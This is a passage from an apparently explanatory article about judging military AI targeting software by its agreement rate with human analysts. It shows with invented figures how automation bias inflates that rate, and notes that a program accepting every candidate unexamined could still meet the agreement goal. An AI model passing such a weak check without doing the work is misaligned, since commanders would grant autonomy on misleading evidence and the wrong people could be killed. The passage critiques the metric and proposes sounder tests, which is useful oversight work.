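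The figure means even less if the analysts have seen the software's answer. Suppose the only question is whether an object is a military target, and the software is right 90% of the time. A reviewer who sees its answer first accepts all the correct answers and, because of automation bias, 70% of the wrong ones, so he agrees with it 97% of the time. Another reviewer, who decides before seeing the answer, is also right 90% of the time, and his mistakes are independent of the software's. He agrees with it only when both are right or both are wrong, which is 82% of the time. The table shows what happens if the software gets worse (all figures are invented).

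| Software's accuracy | Agreement if the reviewer sees its answer first | Agreement if the reviewer decides first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 82% |
| 80% | 94% | 74% |

The software makes twice as many errors in the second row, but agreement with the first reviewer falls by only three points and stays within or above Pickler's range. A commander who saw only the agreement column might give the software more autonomy.

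Even when analysts decide first, they and the software can agree and both be wrong if they use the same outdated intelligence. Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. If analysts would accept 92 of 100 candidates, a program that accepted all 100 without examining them would agree with the analysts 92% of the time and meet the goal.

Pickler described giving the same target sets to the system and the analysts, which could be a very good test if the analysts don't see the system's answers. His team should report agreement separately for the candidates that analysts reject, because an error there could kill the wrong people. It should also include cases where it already knows the true answer, such as vehicles and decoys it has placed on a training range.
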